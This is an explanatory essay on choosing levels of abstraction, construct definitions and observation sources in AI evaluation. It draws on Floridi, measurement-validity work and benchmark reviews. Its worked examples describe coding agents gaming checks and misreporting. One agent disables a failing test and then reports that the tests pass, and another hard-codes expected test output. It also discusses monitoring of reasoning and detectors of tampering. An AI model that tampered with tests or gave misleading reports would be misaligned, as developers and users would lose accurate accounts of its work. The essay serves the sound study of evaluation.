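# Choosing the level of abstraction and granularity of metrics in AI evaluation

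## What does an evaluator choose when choosing a level of abstraction?

To evaluate an AI system, an evaluator gives it an input, records some of what happens, and applies a rule that turns the record into a number or a grade. Developers use the results to decide whether a system is ready for release, and researchers use them to compare systems.

When a language model (a program that produces text one fragment at a time) answers a question, it carries out billions of arithmetic operations, produces some words, and may set off events on other computers. An evaluator records only a small part of this, and the choice of what to record limits what anyone can conclude later. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps) that is asked to book a flight. The agent may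 finish by writing that it has booked the flight, but the reservation exists only if it is in the booking database. An evaluator who reads only the conversation will mark the run as a success whether or not the reservation exists.

### Observables and levels

A description's level of abstraction is the set of features it keeps. *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) takes a precise version of this idea from computer science, where engineers who build a system in layers need to show that the layers are consistent with each other. *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* (Floridi, 2008) restates and defends the idea, starting from a small unit called a typed variable.

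A typed variable is a name together with the set of values it may take, for example a variable called *result* whose only values are "pass" and "fail". It becomes an observable once someone states which feature of the system it represents. In Floridi's illustration, Peter in Oxford and Ann in Rome both use a variable *h*, with fractions as its values, for a person's height. Peter measures in feet and Ann in metres, so they share a typed variable but have different observables. The same mismatch can occur in evaluation. Two laboratories may both publish a variable named *success* with the values 0 and 1, but if the first records whether code passed its tests and the second records whether another language model judged the code to be good, the difference between their averages would mean very little.

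The set of values a variable can take matters as much as its interpretation. Floridi describes a traffic light in Rome with the values red, amber and green. In Oxford, red and amber shine together for part of the cycle, and an observer using the Roman values cannot record that phase. Similarly, an evaluation with only the values "complied" and "refused" has no value for an agent that does half of a forbidden task and then stops. The evaluator has to choose one of the two, and a reader of the final score cannot see that neither fit.

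Floridi defines a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of observables. In his example, wine buyers use a level that includes maker, vintage and price, while wine tasters use one that includes acidity, colour and fruit. Each level suits its purpose, but recording prices more carefully won't reveal anything about acidity. Floridi argues that the choice of level is still not arbitrary, because people can compare levels by how well they serve a stated purpose.

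Floridi also wants a statement of which combinations of values the system can produce. Any one of the four lights at a crossing can be green, but if they work properly they are never all green together. He calls this constraint the system's behaviour at that level, and he calls a level that includes one "moderated". Evaluators could use such constraints to check their instruments. If an agent can change files only through an editing tool that logs every use, a changed file with an empty log should never occur. An evaluator who finds that combination knows that either the log or the assumption is wrong.

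### Chess along the files

Floridi's most useful example for evaluators is a game of chess in which an observer sees the board only along its files, the columns that run from one player to the other. The observer knows which pieces are on each file, but not how far along it they stand. Much of the game is still visible, such as a knight moving one or two files to the side. But a bishop's move looks the same as a rook's move along a rank (a row), and a rook that moves along its own file seems to stay where it is.

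Over a whole game, captures seem to the observer to happen by chance. Suppose a white knight stands on c3, Black has a pawn on d5, and d1 is empty. The knight can take the pawn on d5 or move to d1 and take nothing. The observer records both moves as a knight going from the c-file to the d-file, but the pawn disappears only in the first case.

The apparent randomness comes from the choice of what to observe, since nothing in the rules of chess is random. If a second observer watches along the ranks and the two combine their notes move by move, they recover the ordinary game.

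An agent that solves a task on Monday and fails it on Tuesday may look unreliable to an evaluator who records only final answers. A record of the tools' replies might show that a search service was down on Tuesday. Sometimes there is no such explanation, because language models usually pick their words partly by chance, and Anthropic recommends several attempts at each task because outputs vary. Uneven scores alone don't show which is the case, so the evaluator has to record something more and check whether it explains the variation.

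For safety work, confusing the bishop with the rook is probably the more worrying half of the example. One agent may repair a faulty program while another writes code that detects the test and prints the expected answer. An evaluator who records only the test result sees two identical successes, and nothing in the data looks random or suspicious.

The full game can be recovered only because both observers watched the same game and could match their notes. An evaluator who has conversations from one set of runs and database records from another cannot combine them this way.

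### Nested levels, disjoint levels and granularity

Evaluators often want more than one level at once. Floridi calls a set of moderated levels, together with the relations that connect their observables, a gradient of abstraction. He requires the levels to be consistent, which means that the finer level's constraint must imply the coarser level's constraint once the latter is translated into the finer level's observables. The detailed description therefore cannot allow anything that the rough description rules out.

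In a nested gradient, each level gives more detail about what the level above it describes. The traffic light again serves as the example. The coarse level has one observable, *colour*, with three values. The finer level has the wavelength of the light, *wl*, which can be any positive number. Two constants mark the edges of each colour's band, and the relation for red is

*colour* = red exactly when λ_red ≤ *wl* ≤ λ′_red,

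with matching relations for amber and green. Each wavelength that the lamp emits belongs to one colour, while each colour covers many wavelengths. An engineer can therefore compute the colour from the wavelength but not the wavelength from the colour. Test results work the same way. If a project has 12 tests and "pass" means that all 12 succeed, anyone can turn the number of successes into a pass or a fail, and nobody can turn a fail back into the number. An evaluator who keeps the finer record can still coarsen it later.

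In a disjoint gradient, the levels have no observable in common. Floridi gives the example of the telephone and the plumbing of a house. In an evaluation, an example would be the number of words in an agent's answer and the content of a customer's bank account. Neither is a more detailed version of the other, so an evaluator who wants both has to record them separately.

These two arrangements help to separate abstraction from granularity, which people often confuse. Abstraction concerns which features of the system the evaluator keeps. Granularity concerns how finely the evaluator divides those features, and also how finely a report divides its results, for example per reply, per task or per benchmark (a standard collection of tasks). Moving from "pass or fail" to "number of tests passed" changes the granularity, while adding a record of the files that the agent opened changes the abstraction.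 On Floridi's definitions, both changes produce a new level of abstraction, since an observable with a new set of values is a new observable. The distinction is still useful because an evaluator who never recorded a feature cannot recover it by dividing a test score more finely.

The computer scientist Jan van Leeuwen has objected that Floridi's levels are incomplete. He would add annotations, outside the formal definition, that state which perspective a user should take towards the level. Floridi already asks for an interpretation of each observable, so the objection seems to apply mainly to the level as a whole. Consider a log of an agent's file edits and test results. A manager may read it to learn how skilled the agent is, and a security officer may read it to check whether the agent kept to its permissions. They agree on what every entry represents, but if the agent finishes its work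 by getting around a permission, the log will impress the manager and alarm the security officer. Adding a line that states why the log was collected would take very little effort and would prevent at least some misuse.

*A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) applies Floridi's method to testing whether an AI system's symbols mean anything. Its formal definition sorts the observables into two levels. The agent level contains the system's own properties, such as how it encodes a word and how it came to do so. The auditor level contains what the auditor supplies: the intended meanings, the measure of error, the test items and the tolerances. If two auditors with different standards compare meanings in the same space, they can get different results for the same agent while the agent-level facts stay fixed. In ordinary evaluations too, a "pass" depends partly on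 the system and partly on the evaluator's standard.

### From an idea to a number

Floridi's method lets evaluators state which observables they have chosen. It is less helpful for linking those observables to the property they care about, such as honesty or coding ability. Measurement theorists call such a property a construct, which is something evaluators want to measure but cannot observe directly. Social scientists have worked on constructs such as democracy and ideology for decades.

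In *Measurement Validity* (2001), the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier proposed a four-stage scheme and argued that disputes about a concept should be kept separate from problems in measuring it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues adapted the scheme to generative AI in *Position* (2025), using text that demeans social groups as their example.

In Wallach and colleagues' example, measuring demeaning text begins with the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by the term, about any group. The next stage is the systematized concept, an explicit definition that connects the idea to things one can observe. Their definition specifies women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and lists linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. For each pattern they define an indicator, the number of times it occurs in an output. Each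 indicator is an observable in Floridi's sense, because it takes whole numbers as values and represents a stated feature of the text.

Operationalization turns the definition into working instruments. The evaluator chooses the annotators (linguists, members of the groups, or paid workers from an online platform), writes their instructions, and sets the rule for adding up the counts. The last stage is measurement, where an output with two animal comparisons and one disease comparison scores 3. Giving every pattern equal weight in the sum implies that each is equally demeaning.

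Keeping the stages separate makes faults easier to find. Wallach and colleagues imagine two faults, a list of patterns that leaves out common slurs and a bug that drops one indicator from the sum. Either would make the score too low. A programmer can fix the bug, but the missing slurs, which members of the groups may be best able to spot, require a new definition. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers often appear to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping, whose paid annotators had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

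An explicit definition does not guarantee a valid measurement. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that one could define undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Every annotator would agree on the score, but it would have nothing to do with safety. It would lack construct validity, the degree to which a measurement reflects the construct it is meant to measure.

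A measured number is usually an estimate of a quantity that nobody has observed in full, called the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues explain this with an imaginary medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. The estimand for each percentage is the three-year survival rate in the wider population of patients. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, the estimands would have differed, and adding patients would not have made the comparison valid. An evaluator of a language model likewise has to decide which outputs the result should cover. Wallach and colleagues distinguish between outputs from typical use and outputs from adversarial use, where someone is trying to make the system misbehave, and a rate measured for one does not estimate the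 rate for the other.

The unit of analysis and the aggregation rule also shape the estimand. The unit of analysis is the thing the evaluator counts once, such as an attempt or a task. Suppose an agent attempts each of ten tasks three times and misbehaves in only three attempts, each on a different task. It has misbehaved in 10% of attempts (3 of 30) and on 30% of tasks (3 of 10). The aggregation rule combines several results into one. Under the rule that gives 30%, a task is bad if any of its three attempts is bad. If all three had to be bad, the result would be 0%. The metric is the whole rule for turning the recorded observations into the reported number.

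The evaluator also chooses what counts as the system. During a test, a model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and limits. Anthropic distinguishes the agent harness, which lets the model act, from the evaluation harness, which runs and grades the tasks. It holds that testing an agent always means testing the model and the agent harness together. Changing the harness can therefore change the score even when the model stays the same.

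### One run of a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a login page that accepts an empty password. The project has 12 tests. The agent changes the login code and runs the tests, and one fails. It then edits the test settings to skip the failing test and runs the tests again, and the other 11 pass. It tells the developer that the login is fixed and the tests pass. The skipped test covered customers who sign in through an account at another company and so have no password on the site. The next day, those customers cannot log in.

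This is one run, a complete attempt at a task with every step in it. An evaluator could describe it at any of five levels, which some people order from internals to consequences.

| Level | A question that an evaluator can answer | A question that stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations (the numbers that the model computes as it works) | Did a pattern that accompanied test tampering in earlier runs appear before the agent edited the settings? | Does the login page now reject an empty password? |
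| Text | Did the agent inform the developer that one test no longer runs? | Is the login really fixed? |
| Tool calls | Did the agent change the test settings? | Did it mean to hide a fault, or did it take the test for a broken one? |
| Test result | Did the code pass every test that ran? | Who or what decided which tests would run? |
| Effect on the user | Could customers sign in the next day? | Did the agent's change lock them out, or did something else fail that day? |

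Finer granularity alone would have exposed part of the problem. If the test result can only be "pass" or "fail", it is a pass. If passed, failed and skipped tests are counted separately, the result is 11 passed, 0 failed and 1 skipped, and a careful reader would ask about the skipped test. But the developer might have disabled that test months earlier. The evaluator needs the tool calls, which belong to a different level of abstraction, to learn that the agent disabled it during this run.

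How much of this matters depends on the construct being measured. An evaluator who wants to measure coding ability might add a test for customers without passwords and largely ignore the agent's closing message. Deception is harder to measure, because the message was literally true of the tests that ran and was misleading only given what the agent had done a few steps before. The evaluator therefore needs the text and the tool calls from the same run, and must still decide whether a misleading message counts as deception when nobody has established what the agent was trying to do.

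## How narrowly should the property being measured be defined?

Evaluators have to define deception before they can count how often a coding agent deceives its developer. They could also measure something broader, such as safety, which includes deception as well as leaking passwords, insulting users and helping someone build a weapon. Or they could measure something much narrower, such as whether the agent reports truthfully on the tests after fixing a login page. Particular hazards, such as deceiving users, and particular abilities, such as logical reasoning, fall between these two levels. Even after choosing a hazard from this middle range, evaluators still have a lot to decide.

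### Three definitions of deception

Suppose an evaluator collects the closing reports from 200 runs each of two coding agents, A and B, and checks every statement against the code and the logs. The evaluator is considering three definitions of deception:

- a false statement;
- a false statement that the agent has evidence against, meaning that something it read during the run contradicts the statement;
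- a false statement that serves a goal, here getting the developer to accept the work.

The numbers below are invented, and no report contains more than one of these faults.

| Fault in the closing report | False? | Evidence against it? | Serves the goal? | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong release year for a library, which nothing in the run mentions | Yes | No | No | 18 | 2 |
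| States that it changed three files, when its own log lists four | Yes | Yes | No | 10 | 2 |
| States that the tests pass, because a broken test tool reported success | Yes | No | Yes | 8 | 2 |
| States that the tests pass, after reading that one failed | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | 10 |
| States truthfully that every test that ran has passed, and omits that it switched one off | No | – | Yes | 6 | 6 |

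The rate of deception then depends on which conditions the evaluator requires.

| What counts as deception | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Any false statement | 20% | 8% |
| False, with evidence against it | 7% | 6% |
| False, and serves the goal | 6% | 6% |
| False, with evidence against it, and serves the goal | 2% | 5% |

Agent A looks much worse than Agent B if any false statement counts, mostly because A gets dates wrong, but B looks worse if all the conditions have to hold. If the evaluator requires only falsehood and a goal, the two agents tie at 6%, but most of A's cases come from a broken tool and most of B's come from ignoring a failed test. A developer would want to respond to those very differently. None of the definitions covers the last fault in the first table, committed by the agent with the login page. An evaluator who considers that fault deception has to drop the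 requirement that the statement be false.

Two phrases in the definition are still ambiguous. "Has evidence against" could include what a model learned in training. Some of the wrong release years would then count, and the evaluator might check whether the model knew the right year by asking for it in a separate conversation. "Serves a goal" could mean that the statement happens to help the agent or that the agent makes it because it helps. On the second reading, the reports that relied on a broken tool probably wouldn't count, since the agent would have written the same thing with nothing to gain. To test whether the agent makes false statements because they help, the evaluator could repeat the tasks in a setting where acceptance doesn't depend on the tests and see whether those statements become rarer.

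### How often benchmark designers define their construct

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examines how often researchers settle questions like these when they publish a benchmark. The review started with 46,114 articles from the 2018 to 2024 proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed these to 2,189. A language model then removed articles that did not concern the capabilities of language models, did not introduce a benchmark with results, or needed audio or video, which left 522. Finally, 29 expert reviewers went through these by hand, also removing benchmarks that only repackaged older ones, and kept 445.

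One reviewer coded each article, answering a fixed list of questions about what its designers wanted to measure, which tasks they chose, how they scored them and what they claimed. The team obtained a second review for 46 articles. Agreement between the reviews averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, so the percentages that follow are approximate.

Designers defined their construct in 78.2% of the articles. Bean and colleagues judged 52.2% of those definitions to be widely agreed and 47.8% to be contested, so only about 41% of all the articles gave a widely agreed definition. Benchmarks for alignment (whether a system behaves as people intend) typically had contested definitions, for constructs such as "harmlessness". In 61.2% of the articles, the construct was a composite of several abilities. For instance, one benchmark of "agentic capabilities"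 required a model to recognise what a user wants and to produce output in a set format. Designers offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid in 53.4% of the articles.

The review covers peer-reviewed conference articles only, so its figures may not hold for the tests that AI companies design and publish themselves.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist. In the part on definitions, they ask designers to define the property precisely and operationally, state what the definition leaves out, and measure any components separately. Where a concept has no agreed definition, they suggest adding a negative one, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. For deception, an evaluator could write that an error the system had no means of detecting does not count, which would remove the broken-tool cases from the example above.

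The other seven parts of the checklist cover:

- keeping unrelated skills from affecting the score;
- choosing test items that represent the whole range of the task;
- explaining the limits of any reused data;
- checking whether models saw the items in training;
- reporting statistical uncertainty;
- analysing the errors that models make;
- arguing for the benchmark's validity.

Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Its designers presented it as useful for probing informal reasoning, and attributed its difficulty to a mix of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that claims about logical reasoning in general would need more support. They recommend rating how much of each skill every problem demands, since a single score doesn't show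 whether a model's errors come from poor reading or poor reasoning.

### Writing a definition in parts

Breaking a broad concept into measurable parts takes time and expertise, which is one reason evaluators skip it. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can produce a first draft of this breakdown. It focuses on the step in Wallach and colleagues' scheme that turns a background concept into an explicit definition.

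Their format for a definition is a "concept spec", which consists of patterns, or short descriptions with slots to fill in. One pattern for hate-based rhetoric is text that refers to a *target group* and conveys a *hate expression* towards it. The first slot takes values such as religion or disability, and the second takes values such as a slur or a negative stereotype. Each value has its own definition. If a spec had six kinds of group and three kinds of expression, an evaluator could report a separate rate for each of the 18 combinations or combine them into one rate.

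Agarwal and colleagues compared three ways of producing a spec for each of two concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy (how empathetic a chatbot's replies are). In the "direct" method, a language model received the format and the criteria in one prompt. In the "multi-agent" method, models reviewed the literature, simulated a discussion between experts, and then drafted and criticised the spec in rounds. In the third method, the researchers translated an existing academic paper on the concept into the format by hand.

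Two experts, one for each concept, scored the results from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including granularity. The rubric for granularity asks whether the definition allows different levels of detail, and what evaluators would wrongly lump together without them. Its scores mean roughly the following:

| Score | Granularity of the definition |
|---|---|
| 5 | It states explicitly what the concept includes and excludes |
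| 4 | Most parts are precise; some are too broad or too narrow, but its designers recommend revisions |
| 3 | It is moderately granular and usable, with caveats that its designers acknowledge and justify |
| 2 | It needs major revisions, which its designers clearly note |
| 1 | It is overly broad and lacks precision |

For hate-based rhetoric, the multi-agent and direct specs both scored 3 on granularity. For digital empathy, the multi-agent spec scored 4 and the direct spec scored 3. The specs translated from earlier papers scored 1 for both concepts, although Agarwal and colleagues point out that nobody wrote those papers with this format in mind. Finer definitions weren't necessarily clearer. The multi-agent spec for digital empathy had the best score for granularity but the lowest possible score for clarity, and all three specs for hate-based rhetoric scored 1 for clarity. In the multi-agent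 spec for hate-based rhetoric, for example, the definition of a target group mentioned some characteristics missing from the list of values, while migration status appeared only in the list.

The rubric also seems to mix several things. A score of 5 requires explicit boundaries, which a very coarse definition could have, and scores from 2 to 4 depend partly on whether the designers admit the faults.

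Agarwal and colleagues used a second measure that does not rely on an expert's score. A language model labelled the same texts under two specs, and a statistical model then tried to predict the labels of one (the target) from the labels of the other (the source). For each label *g* in the target,

recoverability = 1 − CE_g / H_g,

where H_g is the uncertainty about whether the label applies to a text, and CE_g is roughly the uncertainty that remains once the source's labels are known. A score of 1 means that the source's labels settle the matter, and 0 means that they don't help. If one spec predicts another much better than the reverse, it is probably the finer of the two, like wavelength and colour in Floridi's traffic light.

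For hate-based rhetoric, the multi-agent spec recovered 0.505 of the direct spec and the direct spec recovered 0.391 of the multi-agent one, which suggests that the direct spec is coarser, but the expert gave both the same score for granularity. For digital empathy, the expert rated the multi-agent spec as more granular, while the recoverability scores (0.277 from multi-agent to direct, 0.317 the other way) slightly favor the direct spec as the more granular one. Each concept had only one expert, and both experts were co-authors of the paper, so it is hard to know which measure to trust. The study also did not test whether a better spec leads to better measurements. I would not take it as evidence that evaluators can delegate the definition to a model, and Agarwal and colleagues do not propose that. They offer the specs as drafts for people to correct.

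### Evaluating tasks and evaluating abilities

José Hernández-Orallo's *AI Evaluation* (2014) distinguishes task-oriented evaluation, which measures what a system does, from ability-oriented evaluation, which looks for signs of what it can do or learn to do. The distinction is a matter of degree, because classes of tasks can range from very specific to very general.

The right choice depends partly on the system. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, restates Hernández-Orallo's view that evaluating tasks suits specialised systems, while evaluating abilities suits general ones. If a program only reads postcodes from envelopes, its owner needs to know its error rate on envelopes. A general assistant will meet requests that nobody tested, and its past successes are a weaker guide to how it will handle them.

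Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, explains the difference formally, using the terms "performance-oriented" and "capability-oriented". A task consists of many instances μ, such as individual mazes. The expected result of a system π on one instance is ψ(π, μ), for example its chance of solving that maze. If a test draws each instance with probability p(μ), the system's average performance is

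Σ p(μ) ψ(π, μ).

An average score depends on the choice of test instances as well as on the system. Suppose a program solves every maze up to 10 squares wide and no larger ones. It scores 80% on a test where four-fifths of the mazes are that small and 20% on a test where only one-fifth are. An evaluator who instead reports that the program solves mazes up to 10 squares wide gives the same answer in both cases, and can predict whether it will solve a new maze.

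Burden argues that evaluators of general systems need capability-oriented methods, particularly for safety, because evaluations are meant to predict behaviour after release. He acknowledges that to infer a capability from test results, the evaluator has to know what makes an instance difficult and how that difficulty affects the result. Evaluators also risk treating an abstraction as a thing inside the system. For example, a program might fail on wide mazes because of how it stores the map, in which case "maze-solving ability" would describe the pattern of its scores but explain very little.

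### Scales for what an item demands

In later work, Hernández-Orallo tries to supply the missing account of difficulty. His OECD chapter, *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, proposes a list of 14 abilities for describing AI systems, each narrower than "intelligence" but broader than a single task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025), which he co-wrote, adapts part of that list into scales that evaluators can use to rate individual test items.

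Eleven of the 18 scales concern abilities such as logical reasoning or modelling other minds, and five concern areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how much work it involves, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. A problem about what one person falsely believes might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

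Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of the items, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people agreed on. The researchers then ran 15 language models on all the items.

To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues group the items by their level on that scale, leaving out any item that demands more of something else. They fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level, which has the general form

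P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^{k(d − a)}),

where *d* is the level of demand, *k* sets how steeply success falls, and *a* is the ability. When *d* equals *a*, the chance of success is 50%. An ability of 4 therefore means that the model solves about half of the items at level 4, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

This method gave Meta's Llama-3.1-405B an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on items on which it averaged 62%. Zhou and colleagues point out that filling the test with copies of the hardest items would lower the average to below 40% but leave the success rate at each level, and so the ability, unchanged. This holds only if nothing but the mix of levels changes. If new level-5 items were harder than the old ones in some way that the scales miss, the ability estimate would change too.

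The scales also allow predictions about single items. In a simplified example from the paper, a system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the item demands level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. In practice, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical predictor for each model on the item ratings. They compared it with a predictor based on a numerical summary of each question's words and with a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on the text of the questions.

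The table gives the average AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5, and so would predicting the model's average score for every item.

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Word summary | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Items from tasks held out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
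| Items from benchmarks held out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The demand ratings outperform the fine-tuned model only on unfamiliar tasks, where a description in terms of abilities ought to help. Their accuracy still drops noticeably on new benchmarks, especially for models trained to reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to gaps in their collection, especially a shortage of very hard items. That seems plausible, but the study can't rule out that some of what makes an item hard lies outside the 18 scales.

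Using more scales did not necessarily improve predictions. Zhou and colleagues report that six of the specific scales had comparably high predictive power. An evaluator who only wants to predict performance may need fewer distinctions than one who wants to explain a failure.

*Nature* published the work in 2026. Microsoft's post about that version, *ADeLe*, gives an accuracy of about 88% for models including GPT-4o. The earlier paper reports 0.88 for GPT-4o as an AUROC, which is not the share of correct predictions, so comparing methods requires checking which quantity each figure refers to. Other researchers have since used the ratings to select smaller test sets, in *Scales++* (2025).

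### The costs of broad and narrow definitions

Broad definitions combine behaviours that have different causes. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one benchmark of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the benchmarks demand different things. Zhou and colleagues found that a set of civil service examination questions, presented by its designers as a test of logical reasoning, also places considerable demands on most of the other scales in their study. A low score on these questions might come from poor logic or from missing knowledge, and a developer would not know which to fix. Similarly, a prompt set meant to test a whole safety policy may cover only part of it.

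Narrow definitions avoid much of this confusion, but their results transfer poorly. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger ones. Agarwal and colleagues describe a definition of emotional support based on searching for phrases such as "here for you". Anyone can apply such a rule consistently, but it misses every supportive reply that uses other words.

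Adding more narrow tasks to an evaluation helps only up to a point, because each new way that tasks can differ multiplies the number of combinations to test. If tasks differ in three respects with ten possible values each, there are 1,000 combinations, and with six respects there are a million. Burden uses this argument against trying to cover a general system's tasks one by one.

Middle-level definitions look like the best default for general systems, but they depend on a theory of what the tasks have in common, which evaluators have to test. One check is whether scores agree with other tests of the same ability and differ from tests of other abilities (convergent and discriminant evidence). The existing scales cover abilities and knowledge, whereas many safety questions concern propensities, meaning what a system tends to do. A high rating for modelling other minds might show that a system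 could mislead a user, but not how often it would. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of Zhou's co-authors, describes propensities as a future extension. A deception scale might rate situations by how much a false statement would help the system, so that evaluators could see how strong the incentive has to be before false statements become common.

Until such scales exist, an evaluator can make a poor choice of definition easier to correct by recording each of its conditions separately. In the deception example, the evaluator would record whether each statement was false, whether the agent had evidence against it, and whether it served the goal. Anyone who later prefers another of the definitions can then recalculate the rate. The evaluator still has to screen broadly at the start, because a log of only false statements would omit the truthful reports that left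 out the skipped test.

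## What should be observed: internals, outputs, actions or consequences?

Once an evaluator has split a definition into separate conditions, each condition needs evidence from a different source. In the deception example, the evaluator can run the code to find out whether the agent's closing report is false, and check a record of what the agent read during the run to find out whether it had evidence against the report. It is harder to determine whether the false statement served a goal, and some researchers look for the answer in the model's internal computation. To learn what harm the false report caused, the evaluator would also have to find out what happened to the developer's customers.

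### Two maps of the possible observations

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, arranges the possible observations in a "measurement stack" of five layers:

- physical: chips, voltages and power use;
- systems: operating systems, software libraries and response times;
- algorithm or model: the network's weights (the numbers that training sets) and other internal quantities;
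- task or behaviour: answers, recommendations and actions;
- contextual or emergent: cooperation between agents, for example, or agreement with human values.

Measurement is mostly direct at the bottom of the stack and indirect at the top. Engineers read energy use from a calibrated meter, in standard units. Trustworthiness is a construct, so evaluators infer it from behaviour in many situations, much as psychologists infer personality from questionnaires. Direct readings aren't necessarily more useful, however. Anyone with a model's weights can read them exactly, but Perrier points out that what they mean for the model's behaviour may remain unclear.

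*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) uses three layers. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, the human interaction layer covers the people who use it, and the systemic impact layer covers society, the economy and the natural environment. Misinformation is the paper's main example. A capability test can count the false statements a system produces. Belief in those statements depends on the reader, the setting and whether the application labels its content as synthetic. Any resulting loss of trust in the news depends on further factors, such as the strength of fact-checking institutions.

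Weidinger and colleagues take the idea from safety engineering. Engineers who handled hazardous materials in closed processes could examine each part for faults and add up the results. This works badly where software and people interact freely, because harm can arise even when every part works as intended. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once.

The two schemes complement each other fairly well. Perrier divides the machine finely and puts most of what lies outside it in a single layer. Weidinger and colleagues put everything from the training data to the final answer in one layer and use the other two for people and institutions. The table shows where eight things an evaluator might observe fall in each scheme, though a few of the placements are debatable.

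| What the evaluator observes | Perrier's layer | Weidinger and colleagues' layer | Access the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | Algorithm or model | Capability | The weights, or a developer willing to run the measurement |
| Written reasoning | Task or behaviour | Capability | The raw reasoning text, which developers may withhold |
| Final output | Task or behaviour | Capability | Permission to send requests |
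| Sequence of actions | Task or behaviour | Capability | Logs of tool calls, and the files or databases they changed |
| Model plus harness | Systems, model and behaviour together | Capability | The product as its users receive it, or a faithful copy |
| Groups of agents | Contextual or emergent | Capability, shading into systemic impact | Every agent's log and the channels they share |
| Users | Contextual or emergent, in part | Human interaction | Volunteers, or records of real use |
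| Society | Contextual or emergent, in part | Systemic impact | Data from many users or firms over a long period |

The same test session can supply evidence for more than one row. Weidinger and colleagues mention adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave. Recording what the system produced measures capability, and recording how much trouble the testers had measures how easily a malicious user could get the same result.

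### Internal activations and written reasoning

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it works. To use them, an evaluator typically collects labelled runs, for example some where an agent tampered with tests and some where it did not, and fits a statistical model to tell the two apart from the activations alone. Such a detector might give a warning before the agent acts, and it might also catch an agent whose text doesn't reveal what it is doing.

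The detector is limited by the quality of its labels. If the evaluator labelled a run as tampering whenever the agent edited the test settings, the detector will also learn to flag legitimate edits. It may also learn to rely on something that only correlated with tampering in the sample, such as high task difficulty, and fail when the tasks change.

A detector's alarms are even less reliable when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an agent tampers in 20 of 1,000 runs, and a detector based on its activations catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. It will raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of its alarms point to real tampering, and the evaluator has to read the tool calls to find out which. Activations are therefore most useful for deciding which runs to inspect, at least until someone has checked the detector against many known cases.

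Outside evaluators often cannot choose what to observe. Perrier notes that many systems are proprietary, and that an evaluator who sees only the outputs has to rely on behavioural tests.

Written reasoning is easier to interpret. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text may contain the evidence that stricter definitions of deception require, such as a remark that the failing test would stop the developer from accepting the work. But the model writes this text too, and may not mention everything that influenced the result. An incriminating sentence is therefore strong evidence of deception, but its absence is much weaker evidence of innocence. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When incriminating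 sentences become rarer from one model to the next, an evaluator therefore has to check whether the behaviour improved or the reasoning only became less revealing.

### Outputs and actions

The final output is the easiest thing to observe, since anyone who can send requests can collect it. It is also enough for measuring some properties, such as insulting language, which is visible in the text itself. But outputs become a poor guide once the system can take actions.

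*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, illustrates this with customer service. A chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an evaluator who knows the real policy can spot this by reading the reply. An agent may also pay out the wrong refund, or announce a refund that it never made. As with the flight booking, an evaluator would find these errors only by checking the records. The institute recommends measuring the path an agent took as well as the outcome, and checking that the agent did what it claimed.

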